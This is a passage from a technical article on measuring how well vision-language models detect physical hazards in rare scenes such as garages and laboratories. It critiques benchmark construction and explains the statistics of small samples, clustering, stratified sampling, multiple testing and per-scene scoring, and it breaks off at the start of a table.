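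The final check covers the hazardous relationships but not the type of room. An image meant to show a garage passes if the power strip is in the right place, even if the room looks like a kitchen. GPT-5.1 also wrote many of the scenarios, the image descriptions and the questions, so an error it made could go unnoticed at every step.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *EmbodiSafety*, a benchmark that tests whether a VLM directing a robot picks a safe response. They listed options for the robot, viewpoint, environment, risk, task and correct response, and GPT-5.6 combined these into scenario seeds, which specify what a scene must show. A video model turned the seeds into videos, GPT-5.6 selected frames that showed the key objects clearly, and five experts reviewed the examples. Because the environment is chosen separately from the risk, a developer can use this method to request the same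 risk in a home and in a laboratory.

Labels that start as text can describe things that the picture doesn't show. Cui and colleagues, for example, had to delete a claim that a blue flame was visible under a pan, because the pan hid that spot. The number of tasks can also overstate the variety of scenes, as their 1,092 single-image tasks use only 351 images. Some tasks also depend less on the picture than one would expect, since GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-image tasks fully right with the instruction alone, compared with 50.3% with the picture.

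### What an audit of generated media can miss

TSHA's generated images show open flames, water touching electrical equipment, collapsing structures, gas leaks and children near dangerous objects. Yu and colleagues had two auditors check a 10% sample of these images for physical plausibility, looking for faults such as impossible shapes and torn or collage-like pictures. One auditor passed 98.5% of the sample and the other passed 99.0%. They also checked all 400 generated test videos, passing 97.25% and 99.5%.

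These rates are high, but the figures for the videos show that the auditors had no shared idea of what a faulty video looks like. One auditor rejected 11 videos and the other rejected 2. They agreed on 96.75% of the videos and disagreed on 13, which is the total number of rejections, so they can't have rejected any of the same videos. The faults may have been subtle, or one auditor may have been stricter, but a third auditor might well have found other faults.

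The plausibility audit also doesn't test whether generated garages resemble real ones. An image can be physically plausible and still show a spotless, perfectly lit garage with one obvious hazard in the middle of the floor. That hazard would be easier to find than one in a real garage, where a petrol can might be hidden behind a bicycle.

The separate audit of labels doesn't cover rare scenes well. Yu and colleagues sampled 10% of the data and made sure every source and question type was represented, but they didn't do the same for scenes. A tail label of average size would have about 25 items in such a sample, and some would have only a few. If the labels were much less accurate in laboratories than in bedrooms, the overall error rate would hardly show it.

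### Cameras in a real building

Pictures recorded in a real building look real, and LABSHIELD, a laboratory benchmark, used a real laboratory. But a single laboratory has one layout, one set of equipment and one group of people with their own habits, so even a thousand pictures from it may not be representative of other laboratories, including nearby ones.

Real recordings also contain few accidents, and staging accidents is dangerous. Cui and colleagues give both as reasons for generating their videos. If a developer fills the gap with generated hazards, most of the real pictures may show safe scenes and most of the generated ones dangerous scenes. A model could then score well by detecting which pictures look artificial. To prevent this, the developer needs generated pictures of safe laboratories and photographs of hazards that are harmless to stage, such as a blocked exit or an empty bottle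 with a missing label.

### Comparing generated scenes with photographs

Lu and colleagues made a set of real photographs, REAL50, to check whether their results depended on generated pictures. They chose 50 photographs of ordinary rooms from ADE20K, an image dataset, leaving out pictures with people or visible hazards. For each photograph they wrote one safe instruction and one that would be dangerous in that room. They then gave all 100 instructions to the 16 VLMs they had tested on the generated scenes.

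| Average over 16 models | Generated scenes | REAL50 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 60.4% | 73.0% |
| Dangerous instructions approved | 66% | 36% |
| Safe instructions rejected | 13% | 18% |

Every model gave more correct verdicts on the photographs. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the photographs being visually simpler. That may be part of the reason, but the models also rejected more of the safe instructions, so they were more cautious in general. The instructions were also new, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using photographs.

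The models ranked fairly similarly on both sets. Lu and colleagues left out three models related to the ones that had generated the scenes. Among the other 13, the correlation between the two sets was 0.74 for overall accuracy and 0.86 for the share of dangerous instructions caught. With only 13 models, the true correlation for overall accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The photographs are therefore moderate evidence that a model that does well on generated scenes also does well on real ones, but they don't support using the generated scenes to estimate how often a model would miss a danger in a real home.

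Fifty photographs are also too few to give precise results for individual models or room types. If a model catches 64% of the dangerous instructions, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points. There are only eight bedrooms, so one wrong answer about a dangerous instruction changes the bedroom result by 12.5 points.

For rare environments, REAL50's choice of rooms is a bigger limitation than its number of photographs. REAL50 covers bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. GuardianBench also has balconies, basements and home offices, which make up 27% of its generated scenes, but REAL50 has no photographs of these for comparison. An image model has probably seen far more photographs of kitchens than of basements, so its kitchens may be more realistic. A successful check on kitchens therefore can't be extended to basements.

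Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison between their 329 photographs and 563 generated examples held out from training. They found that model scores on the two sets were strongly correlated and concluded that their generated data capture what matters about risk in real scenes. Their published scores for 18 models on the basic question of whether an action is risky have a correlation of about 0.91. But one model scored 16.2% on the photographs and 10.9% on the generated examples, far below all the others. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.60.

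In this comparison, 17 of the 18 models did better on the generated pictures, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues found. Some of the gap arises because about 64% of the generated examples are risky, compared with 54% of the photographs, so a model that called everything risky would score about 9 points higher on the generated set. Since the two studies found opposite effects, developers can't apply a standard correction to scores from generated scenes. They need photographs of the rare scenes, with the same hazards and share of safe pictures as the generated set.

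Generated pictures may still be useful for training. After Choi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM on EMBHazard, its accuracy rose from 58.3% to 71.2% on the generated examples and a little over half as much on the photographs, from 47.3% to 54.3%.

### A checklist of faults and their signs

Developers can check for most of these faults before a full evaluation if they have recorded where each picture came from.

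| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Scene labels overlap | Two people who see only the pictures often choose different labels for the same rare scene |
| Scene and source coincide | Nearly all pictures of a rare scene come from one dataset or one generator |
| The scene gives away the answer | The share of safe pictures is very different in laboratories and bedrooms |
| The room gives away the hazard | A table of hazards by room has many empty cells, or people can guess the hazard from the room's name |
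| Real pictures are safe and generated ones dangerous | A classifier trained to spot generated images also predicts the correct answers |
| Training and test pictures show the same place | Frames from one video or building appear in both sets |
| Many pictures show few places | The number of distinct buildings is far below the number of pictures |
| A label describes the prompt and not the picture | The reference answer mentions objects that reviewers can't see |
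| Auditors apply different standards | Pass rates are high, but the auditors reject different items |
| The question gives away the answer | Models keep much of their score when they don't get the picture |
| The photographic check leaves out rare scenes | The generated set has scene labels for which there are no photographs |

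## Deciding how many examples each rare scene needs

The number of images a rare scene needs depends on what the developers want to claim about the model's performance there. A few dozen may be enough to show that a model fails badly in garages, but showing that it misses fewer than 1% of the hazards there requires hundreds. A test set that copies the proportions of a long-tailed collection usually has too few images of rare scenes for either purpose.

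### What seven images can show

If TSHA's 1,207 test media followed its inventory, they would include about 240 bedrooms but only about 7 items for an average label in the tail. Suppose a model is right about six of seven garage pictures. Its score is 86%, but seven other garages could easily have given a different score, so the developers need a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval works well for answers that are either right or wrong:

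[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model answers correctly on six of seven images of a rare scene, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 49% to 97%. On true/false questions, where guessing gives 50%, the model could be nearly perfect or no better than chance.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 60% to 112% for the same result. If the model gets all seven right, it gives 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval is 65% to 100%. The familiar formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one did well at every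 size.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the familiar formula only for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues argue that when the parts of a benchmark differ, its total size doesn't justify using the formula, and each part needs its own interval. Their advice is clearly safer for a rare scene, even in a benchmark of 1,207 items.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval, based on simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test items, so it also gives an interval of zero width when every answer is right. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items, a cutoff that would exclude the average tail label.

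The interval narrows slowly as the number of images grows:

| Images of the scene | Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

These counts apply separately to hazardous and safe images. If four of the seven garage images show a hazard and the model catches all four, its miss rate in garages could still be as high as 49%.

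### Sizes that answer particular questions

Developers often want to know whether a model does worse in one scene than in another. The number of images this takes depends on the size of the difference and on how often they are willing to overlook it. A test with 80% power detects a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. For two separate sets of images and the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each scene is approximately

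n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. A fall from 90% to 80% requires about 200 images in each scene. A fall to 70% requires about 60, and a fall to 85% requires almost 700.

Adding more bedrooms does little to make up for a shortage of garages. A test with 240 bedrooms still needs about 180 garages to detect the fall from 90% to 80%. Even with unlimited bedrooms, it would need about 125 garages.

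Comparing two models takes fewer images if both are tested on the same ones, because the models tend to get the same pictures wrong and part of the chance variation cancels out. Suppose one model is right about 90% of staircase pictures and the other about 80%, and exactly one of them is right on 14% of the pictures. About 100 pictures are then enough to detect the difference, half as many as with separate sets. Miller similarly calculates that detecting a difference of three percentage points between models takes 969 questions. That figure uses a variance of 1/9, but the assumptions he states give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727, still far more than a tail label is likely to have.

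Developers who can't get more pictures can have the model answer the same ones several times and average the results. This reduces the part of the error caused by the model's answers varying between attempts. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, six answers per question reduce the variance by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. At best, then, seven garage pictures, which still show only seven places, would give an average as precise as 21 pictures answered once each.

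Safety claims are often upper limits, such as a miss rate below 1%. If a model catches every hazard in a sample of n, the upper limit of its miss rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. A model that misses 1% of hazards has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or just under 5%, of catching 300 in a row, so catching all 300 is good evidence for a miss rate under 1%. A 5% limit requires about 60 hazards with no misses, and a 10% limit requires about 30.

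However, even a model that misses just 0.5% of hazards has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a miss. If the developers are willing to allow one miss, they should plan for about 475 hazards from the start, because stopping at 300 after a clean run and continuing after a miss would give the model two chances to pass.

All of TSHA contains an average of about 245 items per tail label, including safe ones, so it couldn't support a limit of 1% even if every item went into the test. Giving all 58 labels 200 images each would take 11,600 images, almost ten times the number of media in the present test set. Covering only the six rare places that Yu and colleagues name would take 1,200. The developers could therefore learn something useful about the places behind the claim from a test set of the present size, if they took the comparison images of bedrooms and kitchens from elsewhere.

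### Many frames from few garages

All these calculations assume that each image is an independent example. Frames from the same garage aren't independent, because a model that overlooks a hazard in one frame will probably overlook it in the next.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if frames from one garage are no more alike in their results than frames from different garages, and 1 if all frames from a garage give the same result. With m frames from each garage, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

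design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 200 frames come from 10 garages, 20 from each, and results within a garage have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 frames are then worth about 30 independent images. Developers who treated all 200 as independent would wrongly think they could reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80%.

| Garages | Frames from each | Total frames | Equivalent independent images |
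|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 105 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 154 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 33 |

The last row shows why more footage of the same garages doesn't help. Ten garages can provide the equivalent of at most 10/0.3, or about 33, independent images, however long the camera runs. To get the equivalent of 200, the developers would need more than 60 garages.

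The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Miller compares standard errors with and without an adjustment for related questions on three text benchmarks, and the adjusted errors are 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large. If the groups of questions were of equal size, these ratios would imply correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The 200 garage frames would then be as informative as about 69, 30 and 19 independent images, respectively. Garages could differ from reading passages and translated math problems, so a developer should estimate the correlation from a pilot with several frames per building.

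Clustering reduces the effective size of some already small samples. If the 11 garage pictures in the test set of Choi and colleagues came from two garages, they would provide less information than five independent images. TSHA's true/false and multiple-choice questions also come in pairs about the same picture, so counting questions instead of pictures overstates the sample size.

Adjusting the standard error afterwards works only if there are enough clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that the adjusted formula still gave intervals with the wrong coverage on small simulated datasets. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters had the right coverage at every size they tried. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters instead of single items. It suits a test with a hundred buildings, but with ten it is probably unreliable, like other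 bootstraps on small samples.

### Dividing a fixed budget between scenes

In stratified sampling, the developers divide the available images into groups, or strata, and decide how many to draw at random from each. If the strata are scenes, this guarantees that the test includes the rare ones. Neyman allocation is the classic rule for dividing a fixed total:

n(z) = n × w(z)S(z) / Σ w(z)S(z), with the sum over all scenes

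Here n is the total number of images, w(z) is the scene's weight as before, and S(z) is the standard deviation of the results in that scene. For right-or-wrong answers, S(z) is √(r(1 − r)), where r is the error rate in that scene, so it is largest when the model is wrong half the time. A scene gets more images if it has a larger weight or if its results vary more.

Consider again the invented model that misses 10% of hazards in common rooms and 40% on stairs, with a budget of 1,000 hazardous images:

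| Weight of stairs in the score | Staircase images, in proportion to weight | Staircase images, Neyman | Standard error on stairs, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16 | 12 points |
| 28% | 280 | 388 | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 500 | 620 | 2.0 points |

When staircases have a weight of 1%, Neyman allocation adds only six images of them, because it minimises the error of the overall score, which hardly depends on stairs. It doesn't ensure a usable result for an individual scene. Developers who want such a result should reserve the number of images their question requires, such as 200 for each rare scene, and apply Neyman allocation only to the rest of the budget.

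Developers who allocate images this way still have to reweight the results to get the overall score. With a weight of 28%, the unweighted miss rate across all 1,000 images would be 21.6% instead of the correct 18.4%.

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on an image classifier. Compared with simple random sampling, stratification reduced the number of labels needed for a given precision by a factor of about ten on one dataset and five on another, but did not reduce it on a third. They grouped images by how likely the classifier was to be right. Grouping by scene would probably save far fewer labels. For the invented model with a 28% weight on stairs, stratifying by scene in proportion to weight reduces the variance of the overall score by only 12%. The better reason to stratify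 by scene is to control how many images each rare scene gets.

Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default, because Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling when they had to estimate S. That is good advice for estimating an overall score, but proportional allocation leaves rare scenes with too few examples, as it did with the seven garages.

S is hardest to estimate for rare scenes. If a model makes no mistakes on a pilot of ten laboratory pictures, the estimated S is zero and the rule assigns laboratories no further images. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025), which applies Neyman's method to medical records, notes that early estimates of S are volatile and that a stratum's next sample can shrink to zero. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) sets a minimum of two labels per stratum, which is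 enough to calculate a spread but too few to judge a scene. A simple correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each pilot. Ten correct answers then give an estimated error rate of 1 in 12 and an S of about 0.28.

*TS-Neyman* (2026) handles the uncertainty by allocating labels in steps. It uses Thompson sampling, which bases each step on values drawn at random from the range that is plausible given the data so far. A scene with few labels has a wide range, so it still has a chance of getting more. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, choose individual items instead, using a second model that takes little compute to predict which labels will be most informative. They report more accurate evaluations than current standard practice, with less data.

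These methods reduce the number of labels needed, which helps when a developer has thousands of unlabelled staircase pictures and can pay experts to check only a few hundred. They are of little use when the developer has only eleven garage pictures, because labelling them all costs almost nothing.

Open-ended answers still take a lot of work to label, because someone has to grade each answer from each model. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade them for TSHA. Fine-tuning raised a small model's open-ended score by 10.4 points according to GPT-4o, but by only 2.4 according to human graders. Testing on more images would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct this grading error.

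Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random subset of the answers and developers use those grades to estimate and correct the automatic grader's bias. If N answers have automatic grades and people also grade n of them, each human grade is worth about 1/[1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)] human grades used alone, where ρ is now the correlation between the human and automatic grades. With 200 staircase answers, 50 human grades and a ρ² of 0.4, the 50 grades are worth about 71. People still have to grade answers from the rare scene itself, because the automatic grader's bias on stairs may differ from its bias in bedrooms.

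### Testing 58 scenes at once

A developer who tests every scene separately will find some bad results by chance. If a model is equally accurate everywhere, testing it on 58 scenes at the 5% level would produce about three false flags on average (58 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 95%.

Small samples make the lowest scene score especially misleading. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in all 47 tail scenes, and the test has seven images of each. The model has a 71% chance of scoring 57% or lower (four or fewer correct answers) in at least one scene. Someone who looked only at that scene would wrongly conclude that the model has a serious weakness there.

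The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a scene is flagged only if its p-value is below about 0.09%. This limits the chance of any false flag to 5%, but it makes real failures harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with 80% power takes about 435 images per scene instead of 200.

Holm's method gives the same protection with somewhat more power. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/58, the next with 0.05/57 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of flags that are false.

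Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, were significant at the 5% level before correction for all 36 pairs but not after. He had only the overall scores, so he couldn't compare answers question by question, which might have shown some of these gaps to be significant.

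For hazard detection, overlooking a dangerous scene is usually worse than investigating a harmless one, so a strict correction at the start seems a poor choice. The developers could instead flag scenes at the uncorrected 5% level and then test each flagged scene on about 200 new images, preferably from new buildings. Three false flags would require about 600 extra images, far fewer than the roughly 13,600 needed to raise all 58 scenes from 200 images to 435. The second test has to use only the new images, because the scene was flagged for its results on the old ones. The developers would still need to correct for the number of scenes they retest, but that number would be small.

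### Borrowing strength from other scenes

Partial pooling offers a compromise between trusting seven garage pictures completely and ignoring scenes altogether. It combines each scene's own score with the average over all scenes:

estimate = b × (scene's score) + (1 − b) × (average score), with b = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies between scenes, s² is the variance of single answers within a scene, and n is the number of images in the scene. The estimate for a scene stays close to its own score when the scene has many images and moves towards the average when it has few.

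Estimating each rare scene separately can exaggerate the differences between scenes when samples are small. Partial pooling can correct this by letting evidence about one scene inform the estimates for others. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a paper on health data, uses it for this reason. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and considerably better accuracy than with separate estimates. Pooling makes sense for garages, basements and storage rooms if they are similarly difficult.

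When a scene has few pictures, the same adjustment can hide a real failure, because it assumes that the scene resembles the others. Suppose the average accuracy is 90%, true accuracies vary between scenes by about 5 points, and s² is 0.09. A model gets four of seven garage pictures right, or 57%. The value of b is only 0.16, so the pooled estimate is 85%, which looks acceptable. With 200 garage pictures and the same score, b would be 0.85 and the estimate 62%.

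*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) tests pooling in simulated school assessments where groups differ between states. For Hispanic pupils in Michigan, a conventional model that pooled towards an overall average produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 37% of the time. A method that borrowed information mainly from similar groups raised this to 92%, with a modest increase in bias. A similar method for scenes would let estimates for garages draw on data from basements more than from bedrooms, though the developers would need enough data to know which scenes are similar.

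The average error of a pooling method's estimates across groups is also a weak test of the method for this purpose. *SureMap* (2024), which estimates a model's performance in many groups at once, measures success by the mean absolute error over all groups. A method could do very well on that measure by improving the estimates for 57 ordinary scenes while badly overestimating accuracy in the one dangerous scene.

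The pooling model can also include buildings and individual pictures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) uses models of this kind to separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores and estimate the difficulty of each item. Developers of a hazard benchmark could use such an analysis to decide whether to look for more garages or take more pictures in each one.

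Developers who use partial pooling should publish each scene's raw counts next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can see when an estimate of 85% is based on four correct answers out of seven. They could also set a threshold for calling a model reliable in a scene. In the paper on health data, a group counts as benefiting from a treatment only if the estimated probability of a benefit is at least 90%. A benchmark could call a model reliable in a scene only if there is at least a 90% probability that its miss rate is below a stated limit. It could also require a minimum number of images from that scene, so that the result doesn't depend only on the average across scenes.

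## Scoring a model scene by scene

A benchmark with enough images of every scene still needs a way to summarise its results. Which model looks better can depend on the choice of summary, the type of error counted, the question format and the judge that grades the answers.

### Three scores from one test

Let n(z) be the number of images of scene z, a(z) the share of them that the model gets right, and K the number of scenes. The three scores are then:

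pooled score = Σ n(z)a(z) / Σ n(z)

scene-averaged score = Σ a(z) / K

worst-scene score = the smallest a(z)

Here is an invented test with three common scenes and three rare ones:

| Scene | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Bedroom | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Living room | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Staircase | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Garage | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Laboratory | 20 | 12 | 60% |

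The model gets 870 of the 1,000 images right, so its pooled score is 87%. Its scene-averaged score is 75% and its worst-scene score is 60%.

The pooled score estimates how often the model would be right about an image drawn at random from the same mix of scenes, which is useful if that mix resembles the place where someone will use the model. The scene-averaged score suits a buyer who doesn't know where the model will be used and wants every kind of place to count equally. The worst-scene score helps decide whether there is any kind of place where nobody should rely on the model.

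A pooled score well above the scene average is a sign that the model does worse in scenes with fewer examples. A small gap doesn't rule out poor results in some rare scenes, because good results in others can offset them. If the model had scored 100% on staircases and in garages but 70% in laboratories, the pooled score and the scene average would both be about 90%.

The scene average is also less certain than the pooled score. In the invented test, its standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 for the pooled score. Almost all of the extra uncertainty comes from the 100 images of rare scenes, which determine half of the scene average.

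The worst-scene score also tends to be too low, because the lowest of several noisy results partly reflects bad luck. If the model's true accuracy is exactly 60% in all three rare scenes, the lowest observed score will be about 52% on average. The bias grows with the number of scenes, so worst-scene scores from benchmarks with six and 58 scenes aren't comparable unless the developers retest each benchmark's worst scene on new images.

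This score is a version of worst-group accuracy, which became common in research on image classifiers around 2020. A standard example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds, trained on pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water. The classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on the few waterbirds photographed on land, because it has partly learned to recognise the background.

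Papers on long-tailed recognition, where a classifier has many training images of some classes and few of others, commonly report accuracy for three groups of classes, as a compromise between one overall score and hundreds of separate ones. The groups are classes with more than 100 training images, those with 20 to 100, and those with fewer than 20. The test sets usually contain the same number of images for every class, so the imbalance in the training data doesn't make the results for rare classes noisier.

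Combining scenes into bands narrows the confidence interval when each scene has few examples. In the invented test, the three rare scenes together have 60 correct answers out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 69%. The interval for laboratories alone is 39% to 78%. But a band's score can hide failures in individual scenes. The model would also get 60 correct answers if it scored 80% on staircases and 40% in both garages and laboratories.

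### A published table by scene

*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash, 2026) reports accuracy by scene for VLMs and for people. In its test, which isn't about hazards, the model sees two views of a realistic computer-rendered place and has to name the one object whose position or shape is impossible given how the camera moved. To make each pair, the researchers erased an object from the second view and pasted in the same object as it appeared from a third viewpoint. The model answers with the letter that labels the object, and random guessing would be right 7.9% of the time.

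The table gives the results for people and two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a medium reasoning budget and Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs in each scene, but its percentages imply it. For example, every model's lounge score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 125, and the pair counts derived this way for the ten scenes add up to the stated total of 615. The last two rows are calculated from the scene scores.

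| Scene | Pairs | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lounge | 125 | 88.9% | 36.0% | 18.4% |
| Kitchen | 117 | 83.3% | 23.9% | 30.8% |
| Study | 109 | 81.0% | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| Hallway | 67 | 85.9% | 29.9% | 25.4% |
| Bedroom | 63 | 85.7% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Bathroom | 45 | 83.9% | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Patio | 35 | 87.5% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| Restaurant | 25 | 80.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
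| Entertainment | 15 | 82.4% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 14 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Pooled score | 615 | 84.8% | 29.4% | 27.6% |
| Scene-averaged score | | 83.9% | 29.9% | 30.7% |
| Worst-scene score | | 80.0% | 20.0% | 18.4% |

Gemini has the higher pooled score, but Qwen has the higher scene average. Qwen does badly in lounges, which make up a fifth of the test but only a tenth of the scene average. Neither lead is large enough to rule out chance, so this table doesn't show that either model is better overall. The reversal does show that the same answers can produce a different ranking depending on which score is used.

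People did better than both models by at least 30 percentage points in every scene, so the models have difficulty with this task in ordinary places as well as unusual ones.

The evidence that the models do better in some scenes than in others is weaker. Khangaonkar and colleagues conclude from the variation between categories that the models' understanding of space is brittle. But a chi-squared test, which checks whether scores differ between scenes by more than chance would produce, gives a p-value of about 0.3 for each of the two models. In the scenes with the fewest questions, a few answers change the score a lot. Gemini's 20% in the entertainment scenes is three correct answers out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 45%.

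The difference between the models that stands out is in lounges, where Gemini was right about 45 of the 125 pairs and Qwen about 23. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even after correcting for ten scenes. Khangaonkar and colleagues also point to GPT-5's strong result in bedrooms, where it got 30 of 63 right (48%) with a low reasoning budget, compared with 33% in the other scenes. That difference would not be statistically significant after the same correction.

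The human scores give a rough check on whether some scenes are harder than others. They vary by only nine points across scenes, and people did slightly better on patios than in kitchens, so a model's low score on patios probably isn't due to unclear images. The human percentages don't fit the numbers of pairs, though, so they must be based on a different number of answers, and their precision is hard to judge.

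The scene labels also have a weakness, because they come from two of the models under test. Qwen3-VL 8B wrote a caption for each scene, and GPT-5 then created nine categories from the captions, such as lounge, and sorted the scenes into them. There is no category for garages, laboratories or staircases.

Khangaonkar and colleagues could probably determine whether the scenes differ, because their method makes new pairs automatically. They generated more than 10,000 pairs before selecting the 615 by hand. They also generated another 39,000 from over 6,900 real places, including malls and gyms. Sorting even part of this larger set by place would give far more than 15 or 25 examples of a rare scene, although people would have to check some of the pairs.

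### Weak groups that have no scene label

Scene labels may not be the best way to find a model's weaknesses. When Khangaonkar and colleagues divided their pairs into three equal groups by the object's distance from the camera, GPT-5 with a low reasoning budget got 27% of the near objects right and 45% of the far ones. With 205 pairs in each group, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some other models did better on near objects. Llama 3.2, for example, got 31% of the near objects right and 16% of the far ones.

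The type of object mattered even more for Qwen3-VL 8B. It found 67% of the 27 misplaced lamps, 16% of the 118 chairs, and none of the floor mats or 13 tables. A developer who looked only at its scores by room would have missed these differences. Some of the groups are small, but the gap between lamps and chairs is still large.

These examples use labels that somebody chose in advance, but slice-discovery tools look for groups of images where the model is often wrong without needing such labels. A typical tool represents each image as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images, then groups the images and checks the model's error rate in each group. A person or a language model then looks at the images in a group with many errors and describes what they have in common. Xia and colleagues searched for difficult patterns in walking routes in a similar way.

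Such a tool could help with a collection like TSHA, where the scene labels overlap. It might find that a model fails in dark, cluttered rooms, whether they are labeled "garage", "storage room" or "closet". But it can't find failures in kinds of places missing from the collection, and it may split the few garage images among several groups.

Each weak group it finds also needs a retest on new images, just like a scene with a low score.

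### Separate misses from false alarms

A model that calls every garage dangerous catches all the garage hazards, but its accuracy there depends on which pictures the developers collected. It scores 50% if half of the garage pictures show a hazard, and an excellent-looking 90% if nine-tenths do.

*EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on generated five-second videos from a robot's point of view in homes and factories. It labelled every half-second as safe or unsafe and asked each model to judge each one without seeing what came next. About 74% of the half-seconds in the main set were safe, so a model that never raised an alarm would be right about 74% of the time. The paper therefore reports misses and false alarms separately.

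| Model | Unsafe half-seconds missed | Safe half-seconds with a false alarm | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 85.1% | 3.0% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.2% | 39.9% | 64% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 24.4% | 18.5% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 50.4% | 6.6% | 82% |

The last column gives accuracy, calculated from the two rates and the share of safe half-seconds. The model that missed 85% of the danger has higher accuracy than Gemma, and the model that missed half of it has the highest.

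Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hazardous items and its accuracy on safe ones, corrects for an uneven share of hazards. Over whole videos, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 have almost identical balanced accuracies, 87.2% and 87.1%. But a video counts as flagged if the model raises the alarm at any point, so these scores can hide an important difference in how much of the danger each model missed. Judging whether a robot would stop in time requires results for shorter intervals.

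Panpatil and colleagues also show that a model can look robust because it raises alarms too often. They made pairs of videos showing the same hazard, with a truthful sign in one scene and a misleading sign in the other. Gemma missed only 0.6% of the hazards with truthful signs and 6.4% of those with misleading signs, so the signs seemed to have little effect on it. But it also raised alarms in 65% of the safe videos, and a model that warns so often will rarely miss a hazard, whatever the sign says.

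Comparing scenes also requires safe pictures. A model with a lower miss rate in laboratories than in kitchens may be better at detecting hazards in laboratories, or it may just label most laboratory pictures dangerous, whether or not they show a hazard. Testing it on safe laboratory pictures is necessary to tell which.

### Why the question format changes the ranking

TSHA's three question formats test different abilities, so a model can do well on one and poorly on another. Yes/no questions test how readily a model reports a hazard. Multiple-choice questions let it compare suggested answers with the picture, while open-ended questions require it to answer without suggestions.

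In the results published by Yu and colleagues, the differences are dramatic:

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
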